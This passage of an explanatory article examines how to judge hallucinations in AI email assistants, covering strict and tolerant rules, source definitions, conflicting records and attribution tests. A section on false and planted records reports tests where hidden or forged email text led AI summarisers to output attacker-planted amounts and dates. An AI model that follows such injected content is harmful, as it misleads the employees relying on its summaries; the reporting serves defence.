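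Cao and colleagues also used a different model, BART, which is newer than the four that Maynez and colleagues tested. The best of those four was the only one with *pretraining*, meaning it had learned from a large body of general text before it learned to summarise. About 10% of its summaries with unsourced material were true, compared with between 3% and 7% for the others. Such summaries were wrong about 94% of the time across all four models, and just under 90% of the time for the best model alone.

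Neither figure is a good guide to email. Cao and colleagues compared two models trained on different news collections and concluded that much of the knowledge behind BART's true additions came from the BBC articles and summaries in its training set. BART had in effect been trained on other coverage of the same people and events. An assistant that answers questions about a company's mail has usually had no such training, and a private contract has no public coverage to learn from.

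Even if about half of the added statements are true, that is a weak reason to tolerate them, because a reader who can't check an added name or date has a roughly even chance of being misled by it.

Newer studies don't repeat these counts, but they do suggest how much the choice of rule matters. *HALoGEN* (2025), a benchmark that applies the strict rule to summaries, includes a manual check of 100 hallucinated statements from the more capable models it covers. The vast majority mishandled information in the source. Only 17 were extrinsic, meaning that they involved an outside fact, and 11 of those came from one small model, OLMo 7B. If that holds more widely, most hallucinations in summaries by good models are errors that both rules would count. In the RAGTruth data, by contrast, baseless information was much more common than conflict with the source, especially in answers to questions. Models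 may add more when they answer questions because the passages don't always contain a full answer.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They compared the models' summaries with human-written ones on five datasets, using four tools that split a summary into claims and check them against outside sources. The human summaries scored higher with all four tools, by average margins of 0.04 to 0.13. On one dataset, of science news for general readers, the human summaries scored below the models' average when only the source document counted as evidence, but recovered when the tools could use outside knowledge. This was also the only dataset for which the researchers' prompt invited the models to explain technical terms. For the other four, the researchers told the models not to add information.

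Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues attribute this to people more often adding context on purpose, while models more often make things up. The result on science news fits that explanation but is indirect evidence, because the scores cover every claim in a summary, not just the added ones. The researchers also note that what counts as a hallucination depends on the prompt, which may settle some of the dispute. For example, going beyond the document is acceptable when a writer is asked to explain a term to the public, but not when an assistant is asked what the emails contain.

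### Checking whether an unsourced claim is true

A tolerant rule also takes more work to apply, because somebody has to find out whether each unsourced claim is true. *Listen to the Context* (2025), a paper on RAG for questions about climate, describes a faithfulness check and a factuality check. Both split the answer into claims and ask a language model whether the evidence supports each one. They differ mainly in where the evidence comes from. The faithfulness check uses the passages that the system retrieved for the answer, while the factuality check searches a whole knowledge base again for each claim. The paper assumes that this knowledge base contains all the relevant knowledge about the world, and the factuality check is less reliable if that assumption is false.

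An automatic truth check can be unreliable, as Fadeeva and colleagues found when they built a dataset with separate labels for support and truth. They started with GPT-4o connected to web search, which was right about 90% of the time when it labelled a claim true but only about 40% of the time when it labelled one false or unverifiable. They then reviewed every claim labelled false or unverifiable by hand, which raised overall accuracy from 78% to 91% on the part of the data they checked. A developer who relied on the automatic labels would have rejected many true claims, which the tolerant rule is supposed to prevent. Newer models with better search may do much better.

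HDM-2 checks for common knowledge without any searching, by applying a classifier to the internal activity of a small language model to decide whether a sentence matches what that model has learned. On Paudel and colleagues' own benchmark, the check reached a balanced accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 50% for guessing, so it would quite often accept a false statement as common knowledge or reject a true one.

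People don't fully agree on these judgements either. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, had eleven annotators label 660 summaries, made up of 66 passages summarised by ten models each. Most of the annotators were specialists in hallucination detection. Instead of a simple yes or no, they chose among several labels for each suspicious span:

- *Questionable* means that people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination. If the source gives a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes, "almost 3 hours" is questionable.
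- *Benign* means that it is clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports it and a reader would accept it. If the source mentions "President Biden", "Joe Biden" is benign.
- *Unwanted* means that it is clearly a hallucination and not benign. The source either contradicts it, or doesn't support it and it isn't true.

Text with no hallucination was labeled *consistent*. Each summary received the worst label given to any of its spans. From worst to least bad, the hallucination labels were unwanted, questionable and benign.

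Bao and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. After the annotators had discussed their differences, alpha was 0.748 for the consistent and unwanted labels. Adding the benign summaries and counting them as consistent, as under a tolerant rule, lowered it to 0.679. With questionable as a third category, it was 0.58. Before the discussion, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

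Some of the benchmark's examples show why benign and unwanted additions are hard to tell apart. One source describes *Finding Dory* without calling it a film, and the annotators labelled a summary's addition of the word "film" benign. Another source gives the number of confirmed cases in China and other countries on 22 February 2020 without mentioning a disease. A summary called them cases of "the disease", and the annotators labelled this unwanted because a reader couldn't infer it with certainty. The summary was correct, since the cases were of COVID-19, and a true addition of this kind seems benign by the benchmark's own definitions.

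### How the rule changes a ranking

The FaithBench labels allow the same summaries to be scored under both rules. The tolerant column below counts only summaries with an unwanted hallucination, and the strict column also counts those whose worst label is questionable or benign. Each model's rank is in brackets, with 1 for the lowest rate.

| Model | Tolerant | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% (1) | 66% (2) |
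| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% (2) | 62% (1) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% (3) | 67% (4) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% (4) | 84% (7) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52% (5) | 66% (2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% (6) | 80% (6) |
| Phi-3 mini | 64% (7) | 79% (5) |
| Mistral 7B | 69% (8) | 85% (9) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70% (9) | 84% (7) |
| Command R | 74% (10) | 93% (10) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls the furthest under the strict rule, from fourth to joint seventh. The worst fault was a benign hallucination in 21% of its summaries and a questionable one in another 13%. It ties with Qwen2.5 7B at 84% under the strict rule, but the two models are 21 percentage points apart under the tolerant rule. Someone who saw only the strict figures would have no reason to prefer either model, although Qwen2.5 7B produced far more summaries that were wrong or misleading.

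Smaller differences in the table mean very little. The percentages are consistent with 61 summaries per model, so one summary changes a rate by 1.6 points. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo swap first and second place because of a two-summary difference under the strict rule.

These results are also historical, since the models date from 2024. Bao and colleagues chose passages for which automatic detectors disagreed about the summaries, so the rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary documents. A model that often adds background will still look much worse under a strict rule.

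### The Leeds office and the payment term

The tolerant rule sounds as if it would excuse both of the true but unsourced claims about Northwind. In practice, the published versions treat them differently:

| Approach | Northwind is based in Leeds | Payment is due in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | Hallucination, with a tag for possibly true | Hallucination, probably with the same tag |
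| Fadeeva and colleagues | Not a hallucination, because it is true | Unverifiable from the web, so left out of the data |
| Paudel and colleagues | Acceptable if it counts as common knowledge | Enterprise knowledge, which needs a separate check |
| Bao and colleagues | Benign, if the reader doesn't mind it | No label fits |

The Leeds claim is easy to check because anyone can look up a company's address, but it may not be common knowledge, since few people know where a medium-sized supplier has its office. When Paudel and colleagues tested other models for comparison, their prompt told the models to label a sentence "Incorrect" if it was wrong or contained obscure information. The Leeds claim might therefore fail a rule that allows common knowledge, even though it would pass one that allows any true statement.

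The payment term is harder to classify, because nobody can confirm it without the contract. Fadeeva and colleagues kept only claims that they could verify as true or false, so their dataset excludes claims like this one. Bao and colleagues count a hallucination as benign only if world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports it, and as unwanted only if it contradicts the source or is untrue. The payment term fits neither category, because it has no such support but is true and doesn't contradict the source. The RAGTruth tag doesn't help much either. An annotator with only the two emails would have to accept that the payment term may be true, but could say the same of the call on Monday, which the model invented.

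Paudel and colleagues come closest to a solution. They argue that companies can't accept having correct statements about their own business flagged as hallucinations just because the documents in the prompt don't include them. They suggest training the detector further on the company's private data and adding a check for enterprise knowledge. They describe this as an extension and report no results for it. It would also have to handle payment terms that differ between many suppliers and contracts that change.

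The two claims also differ more basically in how they came to be true. The model probably wrote "Leeds" because its training text included Northwind's address. If the company were in Bristol, that text would have given a Bristol address, and the model would probably have written "Bristol". The claim could be out of date, but it is connected to the fact it reports.

The payment term has no such connection, because the model never had access to the contract. If the term had been 45 days, the model would have been just as likely to write "30 days", and it would make the same guess about the next supplier.

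This is also a problem for methods that estimate truth from the model's confidence. Even without the emails, "30 days" is a probable way to finish a sentence about payment because the term is so common. Fadeeva and colleagues' estimate for unsupported claims could therefore be high for the payment term whatever the contract says. They tested the method on general questions with answers on the public web, where a model's confidence depends more on what it has read about the subject.

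Tolerating correct statements that are not in the retrieved text is reasonable for public facts, but the case for doing so is poor with private ones. A company that wants its assistant to supply background such as a supplier's address can allow it and have the assistant look the address up. For private facts such as payment terms, prices and approvals, the strict rule of requiring support in the retrieved text is right, even though it will sometimes reject a correct statement. An employee who needs a payment term is better served by an assistant that searches the contracts as well as the mail, so that the answer comes from the contract itself.

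## What counts as the source

The strict rule requires every claim to have support in the permitted source, which is everything the answer is allowed to use. In the Northwind case, that source is the two emails. If the search had also returned the contract, the claim that payment is due in 30 days would have had support and would not have been a hallucination.

Even "the two emails" doesn't define the source precisely. Dana asked for a signature by "Friday", and the answer gives the deadline as 6 March. That follows only if the date at the top of the email counts as part of it.

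### What an answer may rest on

The first row of this table allows only the body text of the two emails. Each later row adds one thing to it.

| Permitted source | Deadline is 6 March (3) | Payment is due in 30 days (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Body text only | Unsourced, since "Friday" could be any Friday | Unsourced |
| Plus sender, date and thread | Supported | Unsourced |
| Plus the employee's own words | Supported if the employee gave the date | Supported if the employee mentioned the term |
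| Plus earlier turns of the conversation | Supported if an earlier turn gave the date | Supported if an earlier turn gave the term, even as a guess |
| Plus system instructions | Unsourced, unless they give the date of Dana's email | Unsourced, unless they give Northwind's term |
| Plus records that the search missed | Supported if another email gives the date | Supported by the contract |
| Plus general company knowledge | Unsourced | Arguable, if the company usually pays in 30 days |

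**Metadata.** An email is hard to interpret without its sender and date. "I can offer 12 months" is Northwind's offer only because Dana sent it. Some programs strip this information out before building the prompt, so the model has to guess which Friday Dana meant. A judge who can see the date would mark a correct guess as supported, so the judge should see exactly what the model received.

Metadata can also mislead. If a colleague forwards Dana's email on Tuesday 10 March and the program keeps only the date of the forward, "Friday" appears to mean 13 March. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) tested something similar by showing models a chess board along with a line of standard notation for the position, with two pieces swapped. GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0%, and that of OpenAI's o3 from 2.0% to 6.0%, although the correct board was still in the prompt. The error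 rates of some weaker models, which were much higher to begin with, hardly changed.

**The employee's own words.** An employee might ask, "Given that payment is due in 30 days, what else did Northwind agree?" If the question is a permitted source, an answer that repeats the payment term is supported, and the employee may think the mailbox confirmed it. Liu and colleagues avoid this by ranking the retrieved document above anything in the question. In their Freedonia example, the user's question places the fictional country on the east coast, and the model invents a capital and says it is on the east coast. They mark the location claim false under this policy.

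Some evidence suggests that models don't simply accept what users tell them. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents, which are models that can search and take actions, on tasks where an action was safe only if nothing else depended on a record. When something did depend on it, 27 agents went ahead about two thirds of the time. When the user also wrongly claimed that nothing depended on it, they went ahead less than a third of the time, apparently because the claim prompted them to check the search result. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), the requester told agents that a missing record had already been checked and was satisfactory. In three setups, the agents acted in 6, 10 and 6 of 43 cases, fewer than when the record was missing and the requester didn't claim this. Both experiments measured actions, so they don't show whether the same models would repeat a user's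 claim in a summary.

The employee's words are good evidence of what the employee said, so an assistant can answer, "You mentioned 30 days, but I haven't found that in the emails." Both claims in that answer are supported.

If the whole conversation counts as a source, a hallucination in one answer can support a later answer. Suppose the assistant's first answer includes the invented payment term, and the employee then asks when the first invoice will fall due. An answer based on 30 days would agree with the conversation. The assistant's own statements should therefore not count as a source. Records it retrieved in earlier turns should still count, because otherwise the deadline would have no source whenever a follow-up question didn't retrieve Dana's email again.

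**System instructions** are the developer's standing text at the start of the prompt. They often include facts, such as today's date, and are a legitimate source for them. If they give the company's standard payment term as 30 days, they support a sentence about the standard term, but not one about the term Northwind agreed to.

**Records that the search missed.** Liu and colleagues' retrieval example uses a wide reference world, which includes the entire searchable collection. For Northwind, this would make the payment term correct even though the model guessed it. But if Dana moved the deadline to 13 March in an email that the search missed, the claim about 6 March would conflict with the mailbox despite agreeing with the retrieved text. The wide source is useful for testing the whole assistant because it exposes bad searches. The narrow source is fairer for judging the extraction function,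 since a model can't report an email it never received and shouldn't get credit for guessing its contents.

**General company knowledge.** Staff may know that the firm pays most suppliers in 30 days, but an employee who doubts the claim has no document to check. The same is true of the "enterprise knowledge" that Paudel and colleagues want detectors to recognise, unless someone has written it down. The assistant can then retrieve it like any other record.

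A sensible default for an email assistant is to treat only the records retrieved during the conversation and their metadata as evidence of what a supplier agreed to. Other material can support other kinds of claims.

### Empty fields and empty searches

Databases often mark a field with no value as *null*. The venue records in the RAGTruth dataset contained nulls, and Niu and colleagues noticed that models often treated them as "no". A null for outdoor seating, for example, might become "the restaurant has no outdoor seating". The annotators labelled such statements as hallucinations because the records normally used "False" or "No" for a negative, so a null meant the value was unknown.

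They also tagged these statements separately, so we can see how much one convention can affect a result. Nulls accounted for 1,642 hallucinated spans, or 17.7% of those in the venue descriptions. They made up 209 of GPT-4's 354 spans but only 69 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 384. Without them, GPT-4 has 145 hallucinated spans and GPT-3.5 Turbo has 315, which widens GPT-4's lead from 30 spans to 170.

A null sometimes means "no". In a staff database, a blank leaving date usually means the person still works there. A developer who knows this can declare it for that field, which is the local closed-world assumption that Belardinelli and colleagues describe. Without that declaration, the safe answer is that the record doesn't give a value.

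An empty search result needs the same care. Suppose the assistant searches the mailbox for Northwind's payment terms and finds nothing. It could then make any of these claims:

- "I found no email about payment terms." The record of the search supports this, provided that the permitted source includes that record.
- "No email mentions payment terms." This needs a complete check of the mailbox. A search can miss an email because it uses different words, sits in an attachment or ranks too low.
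- "Northwind has set no payment terms." Even a complete check of the mailbox wouldn't support this, because the terms could be in a contract or have been agreed by phone.

Only the first is safe after an ordinary search. *PhantomBench* (2026) shows that absence from even a huge collection is weak evidence that something does not exist. It treated generated terms as non-existent if they did not appear in a large body of web text, but a later web search flagged 4.6% of them as existing.

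Failed searches are also often hard to notice, because most search tools return a fixed number of the best-matching passages even if none is relevant. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) studied this by taking a searchable copy of Wikipedia and removing every passage that could answer a question. All the models they tested gave wrong answers to a large share of the questions, and 65% of those answers copied words from an irrelevant passage. Someone checking carelessly for support might accept some of these answers because the copied words appear in the retrieved text.

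The researchers then changed the tool to return a notice, instead of passages, that the search had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. Across two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5% on average. An empty list with no explanation was less effective for Haiku. On Natural Questions, Haiku declined to answer 15.6% of the time with ordinary results, 25.3% with an empty list and 34.2% with the explanation.

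Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 hardly responded to the message. They answered from memory and were right 39% of the time. Under the strict rule, those correct answers are unsourced. With private email, far fewer answers would be correct.

Models also have trouble identifying questions that the evidence doesn't settle. In another part of *HalluWorld*, Liu and colleagues gave models long logs of commands from software projects and asked some questions that could not be answered from the logs. Even the best performers, GPT-5.5 and o3, got 23.1% of these questions wrong, though newer models may do better.

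### Records that disagree or are out of date

Suppose Dana writes again on 9 March to raise the price to $52,000, and the search returns both offers. Whether "$48,000" is a hallucination then depends on the rule for choosing between conflicting sources, called the conflict policy.

| Policy | "The price is $48,000" | "The price is $52,000" |
|---|---|---|
| Any returned record is enough | Supported | Supported |
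| The latest record wins | Contradicted | Supported |
| A signed contract outranks email, and the company had already signed at $48,000 | Supported | Contradicted |
| The answer must report the disagreement | Incomplete | Incomplete |

A developer who leaves the policy out still makes this choice. A detector that looks for any matching passage applies the first policy, so it counts two incompatible prices as supported. Liu and colleagues accept that no single order of precedence suits every task.

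Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, argue that how a model should answer depends on why its sources disagree. They collected Google results for 458 questions and had expert annotators classify how the results related to one another. If some pages are out of date, the answer should prioritize current information. If experts disagree, the answer should describe both sides neutrally. If a page is wrong, the answer should ignore it. If sources only appear to conflict because they answer different versions of the question, the answer should combine them.

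A model needs to see enough of each record to sort conflicts this way. Cattan and colleagues found that search snippets gave several apparently contradictory dates for when Toyota "first came", including 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different events, such as the founding of different divisions. Similarly, two prices in short extracts from Dana's emails could be for different contract lengths.

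*ConflictRAG* (2026) turns a similar scheme into a procedure. For conflicts over time, it ranks documents by date and notes what has changed. For conflicting facts, a language model scores each document from 0 to 1 on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others. The method then calculates how much each criterion should count. With *m* documents, and with *p*ᵢⱼ as document *i*'s share of the total score on criterion *j*:

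*E*ⱼ = −(1 / ln *m*) Σᵢ *p*ᵢⱼ ln *p*ᵢⱼ

*w*ⱼ = (1 − *E*ⱼ) / Σₖ (1 − *E*ₖ)

*E*ⱼ is 1 when all the documents score the same on a criterion, so that criterion gets a weight *w*ⱼ of zero. For instance, recency can't help choose between two emails that arrived on the same day. The formula gives more weight to criteria that separate the documents, which are not always the ones that matter. A very detailed email could score highest on specificity and still be wrong. *ConflictRAG* also acknowledges that consistency can favour an incorrect majority. If four colleagues repeat a mistaken price, the system may choose it over Dana's.

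"The latest record wins" sounds like the obvious policy for email, but it has exceptions:

- **A forwarded quotation.** A message from 12 March that forwards Dana's first offer is newer than the price rise but contains the older price. The relevant date is that of the quoted message, and its author is Dana, not the colleague who forwarded it.
- **A draft.** An unsent reply accepting $48,000 may be the newest item in the mailbox, but nobody has accepted anything. It supports only the claim that someone drafted an acceptance.
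- **A later message from someone else.** A colleague who writes "I think it's still $48,000" on 13 March doesn't change what Northwind is offering.

The best policy is probably to use the latest message from the person entitled to decide the matter and to mention any earlier version that the reader might be relying on. For example, both emails support the answer "Dana offered $48,000 on 3 March and raised it to $52,000 on 9 March". This answer is also consistent with *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for whether agents know when to stop. When sources contradict one another, the benchmark treats telling the user as the correct response, because carrying on would mean "silently privileging one source".

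None of these policies helps if the search returns only the first offer, because the retrieved text then contains no disagreement to resolve.

### False and planted records

A support check also relies on the sender being honest. If a fraudster poses as Northwind and emails new bank details, an assistant can report them accurately and pass every faithfulness check. Cattan and colleagues' advice to disregard false sources is hard to follow here, because the model must first recognise that the source is false. There is little practice at this in their dataset, where only five of the 458 questions involved misinformation, which they suggest is because search engines demote unreliable pages. A mailbox has spam filters, but anyone who knows the address can try to get past them.

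Attackers can also target the assistant. In August 2026, the security company Forcepoint tested an AI email summariser on two versions of a message, one with hidden text. All ten summaries of the clean version named the right contact and deadline, while all ten of the other version gave a planted amount and date and left out the real contact and deadline. In October, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as people.

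eSecurity Planet's *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* describes tests in which Outlook's summary feature sometimes detected suspicious instructions and refused to summarize, while Microsoft's Copilot in Teams was the most likely to reproduce the attacker's text.

Whether a summary based on hidden text is a hallucination depends on what counts as the source. The full message file supports the planted amount, but the text the employee sees on opening the email does not. The visible text is the better standard because the employee asked about an email that people can read. But it doesn't stop every attack. Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, reports a later Forcepoint study in which visible forged content in an email thread changed the summary.

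Attribution offers some protection against stating a false claim as fact. If an email is fake, "Northwind has changed its bank account" is false, but "An email received this morning gives new bank details for Northwind" is still true and shows the employee what to verify. The assistant still can't vouch for the sender's name, which may also be forged.

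## When the source supports a claim

Once a developer has decided what counts as the source, a judge splits the answer into claims and decides whether a reader of the source would accept that each claim follows from it. Both steps need judgement, and careful people who follow the same instructions still disagree about some claims.

### Splitting the answer

Splitting an answer too finely loses information. Suppose an answer reads "Northwind's price goes up to $48,000 on Friday", but Dana's email gives $48,000 as the price for signing by Friday. A judge who looks for the price and the day separately will find both in the email and miss that the answer gets the relation between them wrong.

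Many sentences also depend on the conversation around them for their meaning. If an employee asks what the offer comes to per month and the assistant answers "$4,000", the claim to check is "Northwind's offer comes to $4,000 per month". Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, call this stand-alone version an *explicature*. It must mean what the original sentence meant in context.

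The annotators could not see the source during this step, because people who can see it tend to forgive vague writing. Someone who has read the two Northwind emails will take "They still have to check it" to mean that Legal has to check clause 7. An employee who sees only the answer might think "they" means Northwind.

### What it means for a claim to follow

Researchers call the relation between a text and what follows from it *textual entailment*. Under the standard definition, from NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), a text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Entailment runs in one direction. Dana's email entails "Northwind made an offer", but that sentence doesn't entail the email.

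The definition is too loose for the strict rule because it assumes that readers bring background knowledge. A reader who already knows Northwind's address would think the Leeds claim most likely true both before and after reading the emails. Rashkin and colleagues propose a test that avoids this problem. They call an answer *Attributable to Identified Sources* when a reader would agree to put "according to the source" in front of it. The Leeds claim fails this test because "According to these emails, Northwind is based in Leeds" is wrong even if the company is based there.

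In their notation, *s* is a sentence, *P* is the set of passages given as its source, and *c* is its context, which consists of the earlier conversation and the time *t*. *E*(*c*, *s*) is the explicature. Then:

*s* is attributable to *P* ⇔ a generic hearer, with a chosen level of confidence, affirms "According to *P*, *E*(*c*, *s*)", read as of time *t*

The sentence must also be clear enough to have an explicature, and the explicature must be a statement, not a question. Whoever applies the test chooses the level of confidence, so two teams can apply the same definition more or less strictly. Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to apply it strictly and to ignore whether the source was right. They also borrowed a guideline from the ethics handbook of the American radio network NPR, which is to consider whether the source would agree with the interpretation. This works well for email because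 the source is often a person, like Dana, who could object.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, define support by logic instead. With *D* as the document, *E* as knowledge of the world and ⊨ meaning "entails", a sentence *s* has support if *D* ⊨ *s*. The support is *explicit* if the document has an equivalent for every event, relation and state in the sentence, and *implicit* if the reader has to infer something. If the document isn't enough but would be with outside knowledge, they call the sentence *Out-Dependent*:

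*D* ⊭ *s*, but *E* ∪ *D* ⊨ *s*

In one example, an article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected six green jackets, and a summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers who know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket will recognize the summary as a paraphrase, but others have to look that up to see that the article supports it.

The Leeds claim would also be Out-Dependent, but the outside knowledge in the Northwind answer adds a fact the emails don't mention, while in the golf example it explains what the article means. A judge of email answers has to allow knowledge that explains the source, because nobody could interpret "Legal", "PO" or "end of Q2" without it. The strict rule excludes knowledge that adds new facts.

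### Hard cases in email

The table gives seven kinds of claim that are easy to misjudge. The examples for strength and hedging add a sentence to Dana's email.

| Kind | In the emails | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | "We're open to a two-year term" | Northwind would consider two years | Northwind agreed to two years |
| Arithmetic | 12 months for $48,000 | That averages $4,000 a month | Northwind will bill us $4,000 a month |
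| Date | "By Friday", sent on Tuesday 3 March | The deadline is 6 March | "The deadline is Friday", in an answer written on 10 March |
| Roles | A colleague writes that Legal still has to check clause 7 | Our legal team has to check it | Northwind's lawyers have to check it |
| Hedging | "I think I can hold the price" | Dana thinks Northwind can hold the price | Northwind will hold the price |
| Two records | The offer ends on Friday; on Thursday, Legal still has to check clause 7 | A day before the deadline, Legal still had to check clause 7 | Legal will make us miss the deadline |
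| Motive | The offer ends on Friday | Dana set a Friday deadline | Dana is trying to rush us |

An answer can make a weaker claim than the document does, but not a stronger one. If the document says a company agreed to two years, the answer can say the company was open to two years. The reverse is unsupported, because a company that is open to two years may never agree to them. Ding and colleagues give their automatic judges this rule, and also allow wording that is less certain than the document's. Even a small addition can make a claim too strong. Rashkin and colleagues reject the claim that the New York subway opened in "late 1904" when the document gives only 1904.

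A claim can mislead even when it is weaker than its source. "Northwind might offer 12 months for $48,000" follows logically from Dana's firm offer, since whatever is certain is also possible. But an employee may think the price is still under discussion, and Dana would probably not accept the sentence as a fair report, so the NPR guideline is a better test here than logic.

Hedging is more complicated when a document reports what someone else said. Ding and colleagues let a summary state a claim confidently if the document attributes it to a clearly identified source, but not if the source is anonymous. This may suit news articles, but it is risky for email. If a colleague writes "Dana told me the price is fixed", the answer "The price is fixed" relies on the colleague's memory of a conversation. "Your colleague says Dana confirmed the price" is safer and only slightly longer.

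The monthly cost in the Northwind answer takes one simple calculation, 48,000 ÷ 12 = 4,000. The harder part of arithmetic is usually deciding what the numbers refer to. Rashkin and colleagues give the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and ask whether this supports a total of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The addition is right, but a reader has to know that these three films are the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the cinema versions. Likewise, adding Northwind's price to another supplier's quote makes no sense if only one includes tax.

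A date copied exactly from the source can be wrong. Dana's email of 3 March uses the word "Friday", but an employee who reads "the deadline is Friday" on 10 March will think of 13 March. The attribution test therefore includes the time *t*. The judge has to work out what the sentence means to someone reading it at *t*, then compare that with what "Friday" meant on 3 March.

A summary can also use only words from the source and still confuse people's roles. *EmailSum* (Zhang, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2021) tested summaries of email threads from a defunct technology company. The models often confused the sender with the receiver. In one thread, Diana reports that two fixes are in an installer, but in the summary Nilesh tells Diana this. The models also missed why people were writing. One sender was circulating meeting minutes, but the summary mentioned only the first item.

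Those models are long out of date, but newer ones also misattribute information. Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, compared BART, an older summarising model, with GPT-4 and Alpaca, a smaller language model. In most of BART's reference errors, it confused what a pronoun or noun referred to, and only 5% of these reference errors credited information to the wrong source. For the two newer models, the figure was 58%.

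A claim that combines two records is legitimate if the conclusion follows from them, and Rashkin and colleagues explicitly allow reasoning across several passages. But the judge has to be sure that the passages are about the same thing. In their study, annotators accepted a passage about "mayer" as support for a claim about the musician John Mayer, while the two experts who checked their work did not. Similarly, when a claim combines two emails, "the renewal" in the second could easily be another supplier's.

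### Tone and motive

Evidence in the source can suggest a claim without establishing it. Ferracane and colleagues call such claims *circumstantial inferences*. In one of their dialogues, Greg and Betsy argue about who will collect Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son". That is a natural reading, but neither of them says it. Such inferences made up about 38% of the errors in the language models' summaries, compared with only 1% of those in BART's. Ferracane and colleagues think many of these inferences are reasonable in casual conversation, but point out that inferring diabetes from a patient's talk about blood sugar is more serious.

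Businesses often ask for this kind of interpretation. Cresta, which makes AI software for contact centres, has a tool that answers questions such as why customers chose a particular plan. Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025), in *FECT*, studied how to check its answers. They label a claim "factual" if the conversation supports it. Their guideline has three parts:

1. **Decompose** the claim into its smallest pieces of information.
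2. **Decouple** words with concrete meanings, such as "plan", from words that interpret the conversation, such as "chose" or "frustrated". The concrete words need an explicit mention or reference. Implicit evidence is enough for the others.
3. **Detach** the relations between the pieces and check them separately, especially who did what and why.

A source supports a claim only if it supports every part of it. In one case, a customer mentioned wanting to see a specific dentist, then said to go ahead and change the dental plan. The annotators accepted the inference that the customer chose the plan for that dentist. They disagreed about whether a customer being "concerned" that a card hadn't arrived supported a claim of "frustration".

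Without a guideline, two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With the guideline, kappa rose to 0.58. Shin and colleagues then removed the claims that people could reasonably judge either way, and kappa rose to 0.82. Removing these claims was bound to raise agreement, so 0.58 better reflects how hard the task is.

The published dataset has 410 claims about synthetic conversations, 345 supported and 65 unsupported. Shin and colleagues list another 84 on which people couldn't agree, 31 about sentiment and 53 about relations such as cause. They tested 17 models as judges and scored each by F1, which combines the share of flagged claims that are unsupported with the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags. OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 0.86, with a detailed prompt based on the guideline and tuned for o1.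 That prompt didn't help every model. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.76 with it and 0.83 with a simple prompt. These are all older models, and the test left out the 84 disputed claims.

In the clearest failure in the paper, the recording contained only a voicemail. When asked what the customer had called about, the model answered "about the management system". Shin and colleagues suspect that such recordings are rare in training data. The question may also have contributed to the error, because it implies that the customer gave a reason. "Why did Dana set a Friday deadline?" likewise implies that Dana gave one. Neither Northwind email explains the deadline, so the supported answer is that Dana didn't give a reason.

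Under Cresta's guideline, a claim about feelings can count as supported on indirect evidence. If a customer discusses a slow delivery and then asks how to file a complaint, a summary can say that the delivery annoyed the customer. This standard is probably fine for finding patterns across thousands of calls, but it is a poor one for telling an employee what a named supplier thinks, because the employee may act on the inference when replying. An assistant can instead quote the sentence that seems impatient and let the employee interpret it.

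### What an answer leaves out

An answer can mislead even when the source supports every claim in it. "Northwind offers 12 months for $48,000 if we sign by 6 March" is accurate, but an employee who reads nothing else might sign before Legal has checked clause 7.

Researchers treat omission in different ways. Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to reject an answer that misrepresents the source by leaving out important context. Ferracane and colleagues count a "missed detail" as an error when including the detail would have made the summary correct. Zhang, Celikyilmaz and colleagues had people rate how well a summary covers the important points (salience) separately from its faithfulness. The two ratings correlated at only 0.36 for short summaries and 0.45 for long ones, so a summary could do well on one and badly on the other.

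Omitting a detail can make a claim in the answer unsupported by changing what the claim means. If the answer drops "if we sign by 6 March", it presents Dana's conditional offer as unconditional. That claim is stronger than what Dana wrote, so it fails the ordinary test of support. Leaving out Legal's check doesn't change what Dana offered, so every claim in the answer still passes.

The second kind of omission needs its own check because a test of support examines only the claims in the answer. To find what is missing, a judge has to start from the emails and decide what this employee needs to know. A system scored only on support can raise its score by saying less, since a blank answer has no unsupported claims.

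### How far people agree

The RAGTruth annotators' agreement was 91.8% for whole responses but only 78.8% for spans. Two people can agree that something is wrong with a paragraph while marking different phrases in it.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Niu and colleagues found hallucinations in 43.1% of the responses. If two people each flagged that share at random, they would agree on

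0.431² + 0.569² ≈ 0.51

of them. The observed 91.8% therefore corresponds to a kappa of about (0.918 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.83, which is still high. This is a rough estimate because it assumes that both annotators flagged responses at the same rate.

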